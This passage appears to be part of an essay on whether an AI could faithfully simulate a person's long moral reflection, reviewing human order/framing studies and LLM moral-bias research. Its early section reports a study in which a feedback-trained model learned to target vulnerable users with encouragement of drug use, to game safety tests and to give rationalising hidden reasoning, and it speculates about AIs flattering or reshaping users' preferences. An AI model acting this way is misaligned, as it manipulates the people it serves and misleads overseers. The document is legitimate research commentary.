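They compare eight objectives an AI might have when people's preferences change, such as satisfying a person's initial preferences, her final ones, or those she would have had without the AI. All eight either encourage influence that the person may not want or make the AI too cautious to be useful. They place CEV among the objectives that treat one reward function as correct. Somebody has to choose that function, and an AI that serves it may still push the person's preferences away from it. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to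 be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI devoted to his ambition would coax him into poetry and keep him there. Likewise, an AI could be right about what Marta would conclude after a century and still make the present Marta miserable by acting on it.

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that allows the AI to act only in ways that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as having the AI do nothing. This rules out converting Bob, but in his case it also rules out every other way of acting. They also find that the same numbers can describe a situation where the influence seems welcome, such as one where the AI is a therapist, so the mathematics alone can't distinguish education from manipulation. Their examples are very simple and assume that the AI knows every reward function the person could have. This assumption makes the result more troubling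 for a predictor, because better knowledge of Marta would not remove the problem.

Later experiments with a language model produced this kind of influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist, and users who were gullible or overly dependent on it approved when it encouraged harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage their harmful habits, while it gave other users sound advice. Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behavior.

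Williams and colleagues simulated the users and deliberately made some exploitable, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens with real people. But a developer who trained an AI on whether people liked its account of their ideal selves would create a similar incentive. The AI might learn to flatter Marta about the person she would become, or to talk her into becoming someone easier to please.

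Williams and colleagues also let their trained models reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. This reasoning was heavily biased towards justifying whatever training had rewarded. If an AI trained this way explained why it showed Marta the slaughterhouse footage first, its explanation would be weak evidence of the real reason.

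## Experiments on people: order, framing and choice blindness

An AI can steer Marta's reflection through the order and wording of the arguments she considers only if order and wording affect what people conclude. Psychologists have found such effects in ordinary people, but experiments on professional philosophers are more relevant here because Marta would resemble a philosopher in some ways after years of thinking about moral arguments. If philosophical training protected people from these effects, reflection might protect her too.

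### The order of cases

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields and with non-academics. Participants read hypothetical cases in different orders and rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad.

One pair of cases came from the trolley problem, which Freivogel's example also uses. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. In Push, someone pushes a heavy man in front of the boxcar to save the five. A second type of pair concerned moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl. A third type contrasted acts with omissions, such as snatching away a drowning person's life vest and failing to offer him one.

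People were more likely to give Push and Switch the same rating if they read Push first. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the figures:

| Group | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophy PhDs with expertise in ethics | 50% | 75% |

He thinks this happens because judgments about Switch are less stable. People who have just condemned pushing the man often condemn diverting the boxcar too, but people who start by approving of the diversion still condemn the push. The differences between the groups' shifts were small enough to be due to chance. Across all three types of case, the philosophers' order effects were no smaller than anyone else's.

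In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 philosophers, 94 percent of them with doctorates, and 921 academics from other fields. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or a new case, Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. The table shows average ratings, where 4 means neither good nor bad and higher numbers mean worse. The last column is the shift divided by the spread of ratings, a standard way of comparing effects.

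| Case | Read first | Read second | Standardized shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

Reading another case first therefore moved the average rating of Switch from slightly good to slightly bad. When Switch came first, 24 percent of people rated Push and Switch the same, compared with 45 percent when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the share was 46 percent when Switch came first and 70 percent when Drop did.

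Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to reflect before answering. They made these participants wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case and encouraged them to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case compared with 49. Reflection also changed their verdicts, since only 39 percent gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54 percent of the others. But the order of the cases affected both groups about equally.

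Order effects were no smaller among the philosophers who already knew the trolley problem (most of them), said they had a stable opinion about it (40 percent) or claimed expertise on it (20 percent). Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, the share giving both cases the same rating rose from 26 to 56 percent when Switch came second. Among the other philosophers, it rose from 42 to 52 percent, though the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

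### The wording of cases

Participants in the 2015 study also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A saves 200 of them. Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read descriptions of the same programs that gave the number of deaths instead, so that 600 people die under Program A.

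Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble in the first disaster problem they read when it was worded in terms of deaths, but only 32 percent did when it was worded in terms of lives saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. Philosophers who said they already knew about this framing effect were just as susceptible to it. The wording of the first problem also affected answers to a second disaster problem, which used the opposite wording.

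Some of this may be reasonable interpretation. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "will die" to mean at least that many deaths. On that reading, the two versions describe different prospects, and the usual choices make sense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second problem as in the first. They also expect experts to know the numbers are meant to be exact.

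### From cases to principles

At the end of the 2012 questionnaire, participants said whether using a death as a means of saving several people is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect of saving them. Anyone who answers "worse" accepts the doctrine of double effect, the traditional explanation of why diverting the boxcar may be permissible when pushing the man is not.

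The order of the cases affected the philosophers' answers. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62 percent of those who read Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who read Push before Switch. The moral luck cases seemed to enlarge the gap. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to judge the two cases in each pair differently, 70 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 percent when both came in the opposite order. Among ethics PhDs, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

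This finding matters more for extrapolated reflection than the shift in verdicts does. A person can easily correct one verdict about a boxcar, but a principle affects every case it covers. Suppose Marta considers killing a pig herself and buying bacon in a shop. If she considers the killing first, she might condemn both and conclude that paying someone else to do a thing is as bad as doing it. If she considers the shop first, she might excuse buying bacon, condemn the killing, and conclude that harm matters less at a distance. She would then apply her principle to leather shoes, or to clothes sewn in dangerous factories. Anyone reading her reasoning later would find a general principle supported by plausible cases, and might never think to ask which case she considered first.

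The doctrine lost support in this way only among the philosophers. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of the non-philosophers did not notice that the principle was related to the boxcars. He concludes that philosophical skill may often be skill in choosing principles to rationalize verdicts already reached. If a predictor made the simulated Marta better at connecting cases with principles, the order of cases could therefore have more influence over what she came to believe.

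However, this is also the least secure of the findings. In the 2015 study, the doctrine was endorsed by 59 percent of philosophers who read Switch first and 62 percent of those who read it second. This small difference is in the opposite direction from the original 16-point effect, and the margin of error excludes an effect that large. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the new questionnaire left out the moral luck and act-omission cases, put the disaster problems before the question about the doctrine, and asked half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle the matter. Even in 2012, philosophers' endorsement of a principle about acts and omissions had not varied with the order of the cases.

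The later study did find that the choice of cases could affect a principle. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32 percent said that it is morally better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way than in a less personal one, compared with 22 percent of those who had read Push. A predictor has to choose both which cases Marta considers and their order, and either choice could influence her principles.

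### How many judgments move

Most of the judgments in these experiments probably do not depend on order or wording. The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton estimated in 2016 that most moral judgments do not change when a case is reframed. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, emphasizes that even the largest effect on the doctrine of double effect involved only 42 percent of philosophers and 34 percent of ethicists. These percentages are differences between groups that read the cases in different orders, so they are minimum estimates of the share of people affected. If order moves some people towards the doctrine and others away from it, these shifts partly cancel out.

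Schwitzgebel (2015) puts the typical shift at 10 to 20 percentage points. He adds that even a 20 percent chance that a view is unstable can be worrying when a conclusion depends on a series of such views. If Marta's reflection had five steps, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of coming out differently in another order, all five would come out the same only about a third of the time. Some of those changes might not affect her conclusion, but a century of reflection would have far more than five steps.

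A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog gives reasons for more caution about claims that moral judgment is fragile. Psychologists once thought that a dirty desk or a hot coffee could deeply change how people judge moral questions. According to the post, later research found that such priming effects do not occur, and more generally that subtle changes in a person's situation do not radically shift her moral judgments. This casts doubt on a study that Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite as related evidence, in which a clean smell affected philosophers' verdicts. It counts less against their own result about Switch, which they replicated in a large new sample.

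In the preregistered study *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, Carl can make loud noises to divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Some participants read that this would save the five, and others that it would kill the fisherman. The wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers.

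Across all five scenarios, the wording affected both groups. The effect looked somewhat larger in laypeople, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Only the disaster problem affected the philosophers by a strict standard, while three of the five scenarios did by a looser one. Horvath and Wiegmann found no sign of the large advantage that experts have in chess or mathematics, and they think nobody can tell without experiments which effects training will protect against. Their finding about the shark is uncertain, because the effect on laypeople would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing several scenarios.

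Horvath and Wiegmann used another scenario to test whether people judge an action differently when they imagine doing it themselves. In an earlier study, 89 percent of philosophers approved of diverting the trolley when they imagined doing it themselves, compared with 64 percent when they imagined someone else doing it. Horvath and Wiegmann found no similar effect in either group and think it probably does not exist. A predictor that built every published bias into its model of Marta would give her some biases that people don't have.

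The evidence mostly suggests that the effects are not confined to unfamiliar cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no benefit from familiarity, and Horvath and Wiegmann's largest effect came from the disaster problem, the best known of their five scenarios. Reflection may therefore not remove the effects just by making cases familiar.

The idea that the effects are concentrated in finely balanced cases has more support. Ratings of Push, which most people clearly condemn, moved much less than ratings of Switch, whose average was close to the middle of the scale. But Drop's average was almost as close to the middle, and its ratings moved only half as much as Switch's, so balance can't be the whole explanation. An average near the middle may also come from many people with firm but opposite views. If balance does matter, a predictor could be fairly confident that Marta would still condemn kicking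 dogs for fun, but much less confident about her view of free-range pork, where she is more likely to need help.

### Whether these are the right judgments to test

Rini finds the results puzzling because philosophers should not need to work out what they think about a famous case. In a reply to Schwitzgebel, she imagines asking Peter Singer whether someone who saves a drowning child can consistently ignore global poverty. Singer has written about this for more than forty years and would remember his answer, whatever the previous question was. She argues that the philosophers who did shift probably had no single settled answer to remember.

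If so, the experiments may have measured fleeting reactions, whereas Rawls wanted moral theory to rest on considered judgments. In an early paper he required these to be confident, stable over time, made with attention to the facts of the case, and about cases that are not especially hard. A predictor could follow Rawls and start only from the judgments Marta holds firmly.

Settled views are hard to identify. The philosophers who told Schwitzgebel and Cushman that they had stable opinions were no less affected by order than those who did not. Rini replies that "stable" is ambiguous and that professionals may be reluctant to call their own views unstable. She would prefer to test philosophers who rely on particular intuitions in their work and consider them reliable. Schwitzgebel expects that people who have published several articles on trolley cases would not show the effect, but he has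 no data on them. These results suggest that Marta's own account of which views are settled is a poor guide for a predictor. Years of messages that return to the same subject would be better evidence.

Selecting firm judgments at the start would also protect only the early part of a long reflection, because Marta would later meet many arguments and cases for the first time and have no settled views on them.

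The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argue that some order effects are reasonable. An observer learns something different from a smile followed by a frown than from a frown followed by a smile. In most experiments, participants also answer after each case, so they may have learned something from the first case that properly affects their view of the second. No one would call it a bias if Marta thought differently about bacon after learning how farmers raise pigs. Horne and Livengood therefore look for order effects that remain once everyone has seen all the material.

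Schwitzgebel doubts that experts learned much from two brief cases of a familiar kind. He also points out that the philosophers answered the question about double effect after reading every case, so learning from an extra case can't explain their shift. This is a good reply to Horne and Livengood, but it relies on the finding that he and Cushman failed to replicate.

Another objection to these studies is that philosophers rarely judge isolated cases in quick succession. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys*, Kauppinen defends the usual methods of ethics against the studies, partly by arguing that expertise with thought experiments depends on considering the scenarios in the right way. An online survey may give experts little chance to use their skill. But this defense doesn't automatically apply to simulated reflection. If a predictor presents Marta with thousands of short arguments in sequence,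 her situation might resemble the survey more than a philosopher's ordinary work.

### Choice blindness

Order and framing effects concern how people arrive at a view. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) examined whether people notice when a view they have just expressed is swapped for a different one. Failing to notice is called choice blindness.

The researchers approached people in a park, and 160 volunteers filled in a survey on a clipboard. Each person rated 12 statements from 1, "completely disagree", to 9, "completely agree". One group rated general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity is more important than promoting their welfare. The other group rated current controversies in Sweden, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

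Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that the government should not monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should.

The experimenter then asked each participant to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed. Hall and colleagues counted a reversal as corrected if the participant noticed it at once or later said something had felt wrong. By this generous standard, participants corrected 44 percent of the reversed principles and 50 percent of the reversed statements about controversies. Still, 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. People who noticed a problem generally thought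 they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

Many participants went further and defended the reversed view. Three raters who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers agreed that 53 percent of the participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. The strength of the arguments also matched that of the reversed rating, so people whose mild opinion had been changed to its mild opposite tended to defend that opposite mildly.

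Indifference does not fully explain the missed reversals, which moved participants' answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants corrected reversals of strong opinions more often, but they still missed 31 percent of reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals. Politically active people noticed changes to current controversies more often than changes to abstract principles.

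Some participants may have noticed the change and gone along with it out of politeness, especially since the experimenter summarized each answer by asking, for example, "so you do agree that" surveillance should be permitted. To make corrections easier, Hall and colleagues told participants that they would not judge or dispute their opinions, set no time limit, and gave them several chances to report suspicions afterwards. Participants who had accepted the reversals generally seemed surprised to learn about them. Politeness is therefore unlikely to explain most cases, though it may explain some.

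Another possible explanation is that the original ratings did not express real attitudes. Hall and colleagues object that half the Swedish population would then lack articulated attitudes on the most prominent moral issues of the day, and that many other surveys would be equally meaningless. That would be unwelcome for survey research, but it doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. People can also have a real opinion and still see arguments against it. Someone who opposes surveillance can probably think of a reason for it when asked, and giving that reason once doesn't mean she has abandoned her view. Hall and colleagues suggest that the results may partly reveal openness on complicated questions.

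They explained the trick to everyone at the end of the session, so this experiment could not show whether the new views would have lasted. Strandberg and other co-authors reported in 2018 that changes in political attitudes after such reversals can last.

Choice blindness could affect a long reflection because each stage starts from what the person remembers concluding at the last one. If Marta's memory or notes misstated her earlier position, she might defend the misstatement instead of correcting it. This might be a bigger risk in a simulation, because a predictor that couldn't process a century of her thoughts at once would have to summarize her position from time to time. If a summary were slanted, the simulated Marta might then argue for it sincerely.

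### Would longer reflection remove the effects?

The people in these experiments answered within minutes, and none had months to reflect and return to their earlier judgments. The results are therefore compatible with two very different views of what would happen to Marta.

According to the optimistic view, order and framing effects are noise in people's first reactions, and longer reflection would remove them. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* describes a model in which more sophisticated reasoning refines intuitions into moral judgments. Someone who reflected for years could return to the same cases in different orders, notice that her verdicts conflicted, and work out why. Horne and Livengood doubt that reading two dilemmas has a lasting effect on a professional philosopher. Schwitzgebel agrees, and thinks philosophers' opinions are unstable and may shift one way on one occasion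 and another way on the next.

Instability of that kind could average out. Suppose the percentages for Push and Switch applied to Marta, so that on a given day she had a 24 percent chance of judging the two cases alike if Switch came first and a 45 percent chance if Push did. If she returned to them on many days, with each order equally common, she would judge them alike about 35 percent of the time. She would probably conclude that they differ, whichever order she started with.

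On the pessimistic view, reflection consists of more judgments of the same kind, each open to the same effects. Marta would have to decide whether an argument was convincing, which of two conflicting beliefs to give up, and whether a new case resembled an old one. The order and wording of the material could affect each decision. If she adopted a principle on the first day, she would not see the cases afresh when she returned to them. Similarly, in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, agents who never reconsidered a case made their early decisions permanent.

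The philosopher Michael Otsuka has suggested that something like this may have happened to moral philosophers as a group. Many of them think it permissible to turn the trolley even when the side track loops back towards the five. Otsuka wondered whether they think so because they first met the looping case alongside the ordinary one, where turning the trolley seems acceptable. When he gave his students a case like Push before a looping case, most of those who ventured an opinion judged it impermissible to turn the trolley in the looping case. His evidence was a show of hands in a lecture. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and saw no strong relationship between the order in which a paper presents its cases and its author's final view.

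The reflection test gives the pessimistic view some support, because thinking for longer changed people's verdicts without making those verdicts depend less on order. But an extra minute of thought is very little compared with what a person could do in a year. Warning people about order effects before they settle on an answer might also help. Schwitzgebel thinks a warning could well reduce the effect, but could also strengthen it by making people more anxious to be consistent.

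A better test would show people the cases in randomly assigned orders, give them months to discuss the cases and change their minds, and then compare their final views and principles. If the groups reached the same views and principles, a predictor would have good reason to treat the order of Marta's arguments as unimportant, at least for questions like the ones tested.

Even if the optimistic view is correct for people, it may not hold for a simulation. In ordinary life, conversation, books and chance bring a person back to the same question by different routes, but in a simulation the predictor determines the routes. Suppose Marta's chances of judging Drop and Switch alike matched the figures from the 2015 study. She would judge them alike 70 percent of the time if the predictor always showed her Drop first, and 46 percent of the time if it always showed her Switch first. With more repetitions,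 it would become more certain that the majority verdict was "alike" when Drop came first and "different" when Switch came first.

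## Experiments on language models' moral judgments

If the predictor that simulates Marta's reflection is a language model, the model's sensitivity to wording and order could influence every step, even if nobody is trying to steer the result. Researchers test for this much as psychologists do with people, by giving a model several versions of the same moral question and comparing its answers.

### Omission bias and the bias towards "no"

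Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that language models have this bias more strongly than people do. The researchers gave the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans the same 22 dilemmas, and asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a person would.

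404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports how people and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5) responded to dilemmas about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant doing nothing. Testing only dilemmas in which doing nothing was the altruistic option would have made the models seem almost perfectly altruistic.

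The models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question was. Cheung and colleagues adapted everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and asked people and four models about both doing something and not doing it. According to 404 Media, this rewording shifted answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the models. Cheung and colleagues think both biases probably come from fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. If so, a developer who only wanted a well-behaved chatbot may have influenced what the simulated Marta concludes.

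Suppose Marta has accepted that causing serious suffering for a minor pleasure is wrong, and the predictor has to work out whether she would give up bacon. If it is strongly biased towards "no", it might answer "no" both to "Would she give up bacon?" and to "Would she go on eating bacon?" Anyone who knew about the bias could get either conclusion by choosing the question. Omission bias is harder to remove by rewording, because Marta already eats bacon, so continuing to eat it is the default however the question is phrased.

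### The word, its position and the verdict

A model that answers "no" might be rejecting the proposal, favoring the word "no", or favoring whichever answer comes last. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these possibilities by asking ten newer models about 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Huang sometimes asked whether the model approved of an action and sometimes whether it opposed the action. Huang also varied the order of the answers and sometimes replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

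The table gives some of the results on a scale from −1 to 1. In the first column, −1 would mean that the model always answered "no", whether the question was about approving or opposing. In the second, where Huang balanced out the effects of labels and order, 1 would mean that the model always affirmed what the question proposed.

| Model | Ordinary yes–no bias | Pull towards affirming |
|---|---|---|
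| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −0.91 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, two settings | +0.07 and +0.12 | +0.26 and +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, reasoning off | −0.08 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred the word "no" and whichever answer was listed last, but it had almost no tendency to reject proposals when the answers had neutral labels. GPT-5.6-Luna would pass the usual test, in which researchers reverse a question and check that the answer reverses too, but it had the strongest tendency to affirm. The usual test can't distinguish that tendency from a preference for a word.

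All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one bias. Huang ran several comparisons on each, so a few of the smaller biases may be due to chance, but the largest are too big for that. Reasoning changed the biases but did not reliably remove them. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting, but with reasoning off it was sensitive to the words, their positions and the labels.

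Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers. They concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral views did not hold up. Huang's results give more reason to think such views exist. When models rated each action on a numerical scale, their ratings were fairly consistent across 24 versions of the question. The ratings also agreed well with decisions the models stated in their own words and another model classified, with a typical correlation of 0.87.

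A predictor could therefore avoid part of the problem by having the simulated Marta explain herself in prose, but it would still have to choose the form of the explanation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models assigned blame differently depending on whether they gave the verdict or the explanation first. Telling the story from another person's point of view also changed their verdicts, while small surface edits had little effect.

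### Omission bias in matched scenarios

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) measures omission bias with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to intervene. Someone who thinks the deer should be killed would answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it shouldn't would answer "no" and then "yes". A model that answers "no" both times recommends doing nothing in each version, although the friend kills the deer only in the second.

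| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

The numbers after the names give the models' sizes in billions of parameters. The larger model in each family had less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least, but it more often made the opposite mistake of recommending action in both versions.

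These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary moral questions. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept only the scenarios on which these philosophers disagreed. Omission bias averaged about 30 percent on those scenarios and about 17 percent on a random sample of all scenarios. The higher figure may be more relevant to Marta, who needs help with contested questions.

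"No" always means doing nothing in these scenarios, so a preference for the word would look the same as a preference for inaction. Huang's results suggest this could matter a lot for some models. Lee and colleagues found that telling models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias and made their answers more consistent, but some of the reduction can come from models recommending action in both versions.

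Some models tend to recommend acting even in the standard trolley case. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the results of asking two OpenAI models for advice 1,000 times each. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever 41.5 percent of the time, while o1-mini, which reasons before answering, did so 99.2 percent of the time. GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man, but o1-mini did in 40.1 percent of its answers. Switching between two models from the same company could thus change a simulated reflection more than reordering the cases changes people's judgments.

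*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest framing effect, from a single scenario given to 82 models. In the scenario, everyone in the world votes for A or B. People who choose A survive, and people who choose B die if too few others choose it. The models chose B 4.3 percent of the time when the wording emphasized individual survival, and 68.8 percent of the time when it emphasized that everyone survives if most people choose B. Wang and Zhang call the two wordings logically equivalent, but only the first explicitly states that choosing A guarantees survival, so part of the shift may come from what the models had to infer from the second.

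### Context, irrelevant stories and social pressure

Some changes to a case add something that people may reasonably care about. A person might refuse to smuggle medicine for a stranger but do it for her own child. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas and up to three variations of each. One variation spelled out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third made the victims family members. Most of the variations made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

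Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Making the victims family members shifted people's judgments by 12.2 points, vivid suffering by 10.5, and explicit benefits by 8.3. These shifts are about as large as the models', but explicit benefits had the largest effect on most models. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as they did. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65 percent of the originals, but its shifts correlated only weakly to moderately with theirs, between 0.28 and 0.50.

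A predictor with these reactions might overestimate how strongly statistics about pigs would affect Marta and underestimate how strongly a story about someone she loves would. Sauter and Schirmer also made one small model more or less sensitive to context by adjusting its internal activity as it answered. If developers adjusted a predictor this way, they would have to decide how sensitive the simulated Marta should be.

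Other changes to a prompt should make no difference. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 60 short stories and pictures unrelated to the moral questions, such as a story about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, and tested their effect on models from four families. Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to follow moral rules and more likely to condemn other people.

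Llama 3.2 3B changed the most. Its probability of choosing the moral action fell by more than 30 percentage points on average, even in cases as clear as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. But neutral stories also lowered it, so much of the drop came from including any story at all. Unpleasant stories lowered the models' averages by at most a little over 10 points more than neutral ones did. GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested, hardly changed in most of the experiments. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) also found that more capable models shifted less, though evoking an emotion could reverse up to 20 percent of yes-or-no moral judgments.

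Shaw and colleagues modeled their test on priming experiments with smells and noises, and it is doubtful that these primes affect people. A predictor that responded to a foul smell might therefore change the simulated Marta's mind when the real Marta would not have noticed a connection.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether nine models would change their answers under social pressure that contained no argument. They told the models that experts or most people favored a particular answer. On factual questions, strong pressure led the models to correct 40.2 percent of their wrong answers and abandon 31.8 percent of their right ones. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8 and 37.1 percent. They conclude that models can to some extent distinguish good pressure from bad on factual questions, but not on moral ones.

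That conclusion depends on which moral answers were counted as correct, and these came from an existing benchmark. Before any pressure, the models matched the benchmark's answers only 50.3 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Equal rates are unsurprising if a model's answers have no connection to the benchmark's, because there is then no reason to expect pressure towards those answers to affect the model differently from pressure away from them.

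Pressure alone changed more than a third of the moral answers on average, which is the more useful result for Marta's case. The rate was just over 10 percent for Llama 3.1 70B and over 60 percent for GPT-4o mini. The models yielded more often in both directions when they were made to reason briefly first. Deferring to experts can be sensible, but a predictor that mentioned a majority view to the simulated Marta could change her mind without giving her a reason.

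### Looking inside one small model

These experiments show that a frame changes a model's answer, but not how. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activity of one small model on 54 moral prompts. It uses Transluce, a tool that lists active neurons with AI-written descriptions of what each responds to.

About 5 percent of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics, and this share was similar for every kind of prompt. In a ranking by activity, the first ethics-related neuron typically came third in trolley cases and ninth in other prompts. Some of the other highly ranked neurons had descriptions that matched the setting of the prompt, such as levers and switches. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's vocabulary might determine which group of neurons is most active, and that the model then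 reasons within that frame. If so, "slaughterhouse" and "family farm" could start the simulated Marta's reasoning in different places before she had considered any argument.

Dasdan and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis. A neuron that responds to levers will be active when a prompt mentions a lever, whether or not it affects the verdict. Finding out whether it does would require changing the neuron's activity and seeing whether the verdict changed, which this study did not do. They also kept only one response per prompt and did not check the descriptions against these prompts. Even a causal result in this model would not show whether larger models, or others of the same size, work the same way.

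### How the models compare with people

Only Cheung and colleagues, and Sauter and Schirmer, put the same questions to people and models and measured how far both shifted. People were much steadier than models when a question switched between "yes" and "no", while context moved both by similar amounts. Some models look very steady on other tests, as GPT-4.1 does when given irrelevant stories, but no people took those tests. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than they affect people overall.

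Huang notes that the yes–no bias persists when a model answers the same question repeatedly. This stability makes models' biases worse, because asking a biased model a hundred times would mostly produce the same biased answer, whereas people's errors might average out over many occasions.

It would also be useful to know whether the order of questions affects models' moral judgments, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman found it affected philosophers' judgments about trolley problems. Huang, Sauter and Schirmer, and Wang and Zhang started a new session for every question, so their experiments can't show whether it does. Huang varied only the order of the possible answers within a question.

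Most of these results come from small or older models. Lee and colleagues, Shaw and colleagues, and Kim and Flanigan all found large effects in models that newer ones had already surpassed when the studies appeared. It isn't safe to assume that a current model would lose 30 points because of a story about a bad smell. Huang's study is the main evidence about stronger models, and it covers a narrower set of biases. Several of the newest models in the study had biases that the older ones lacked, so it gives no reason to expect that progress alone will remove them.

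### Whether small shifts add up

Simulating a century of reflection would take thousands of judgments, so even a small bias in each one could matter. Suppose a number represents the simulated Marta's view of eating meat, and the predictor's bias moves it by 0.1 at every step. What happens next depends on the rest of the simulation:

- If every shift goes in the same direction and nothing corrects it, the shifts accumulate. After *n* steps her view is off by 0.1 × *n*.
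- If the direction varies at random, the shifts partly cancel. The typical error grows only with the square root of *n*.
- If she keeps returning to her other beliefs, they may pull her back. Say each step removes a fifth of the existing error before the bias adds another 0.1. The error then settles at 0.5, because a fifth of 0.5 is exactly the 0.1 that each step adds.

| Steps | Accumulates | Partly cancels (typical error) | Settles |
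|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

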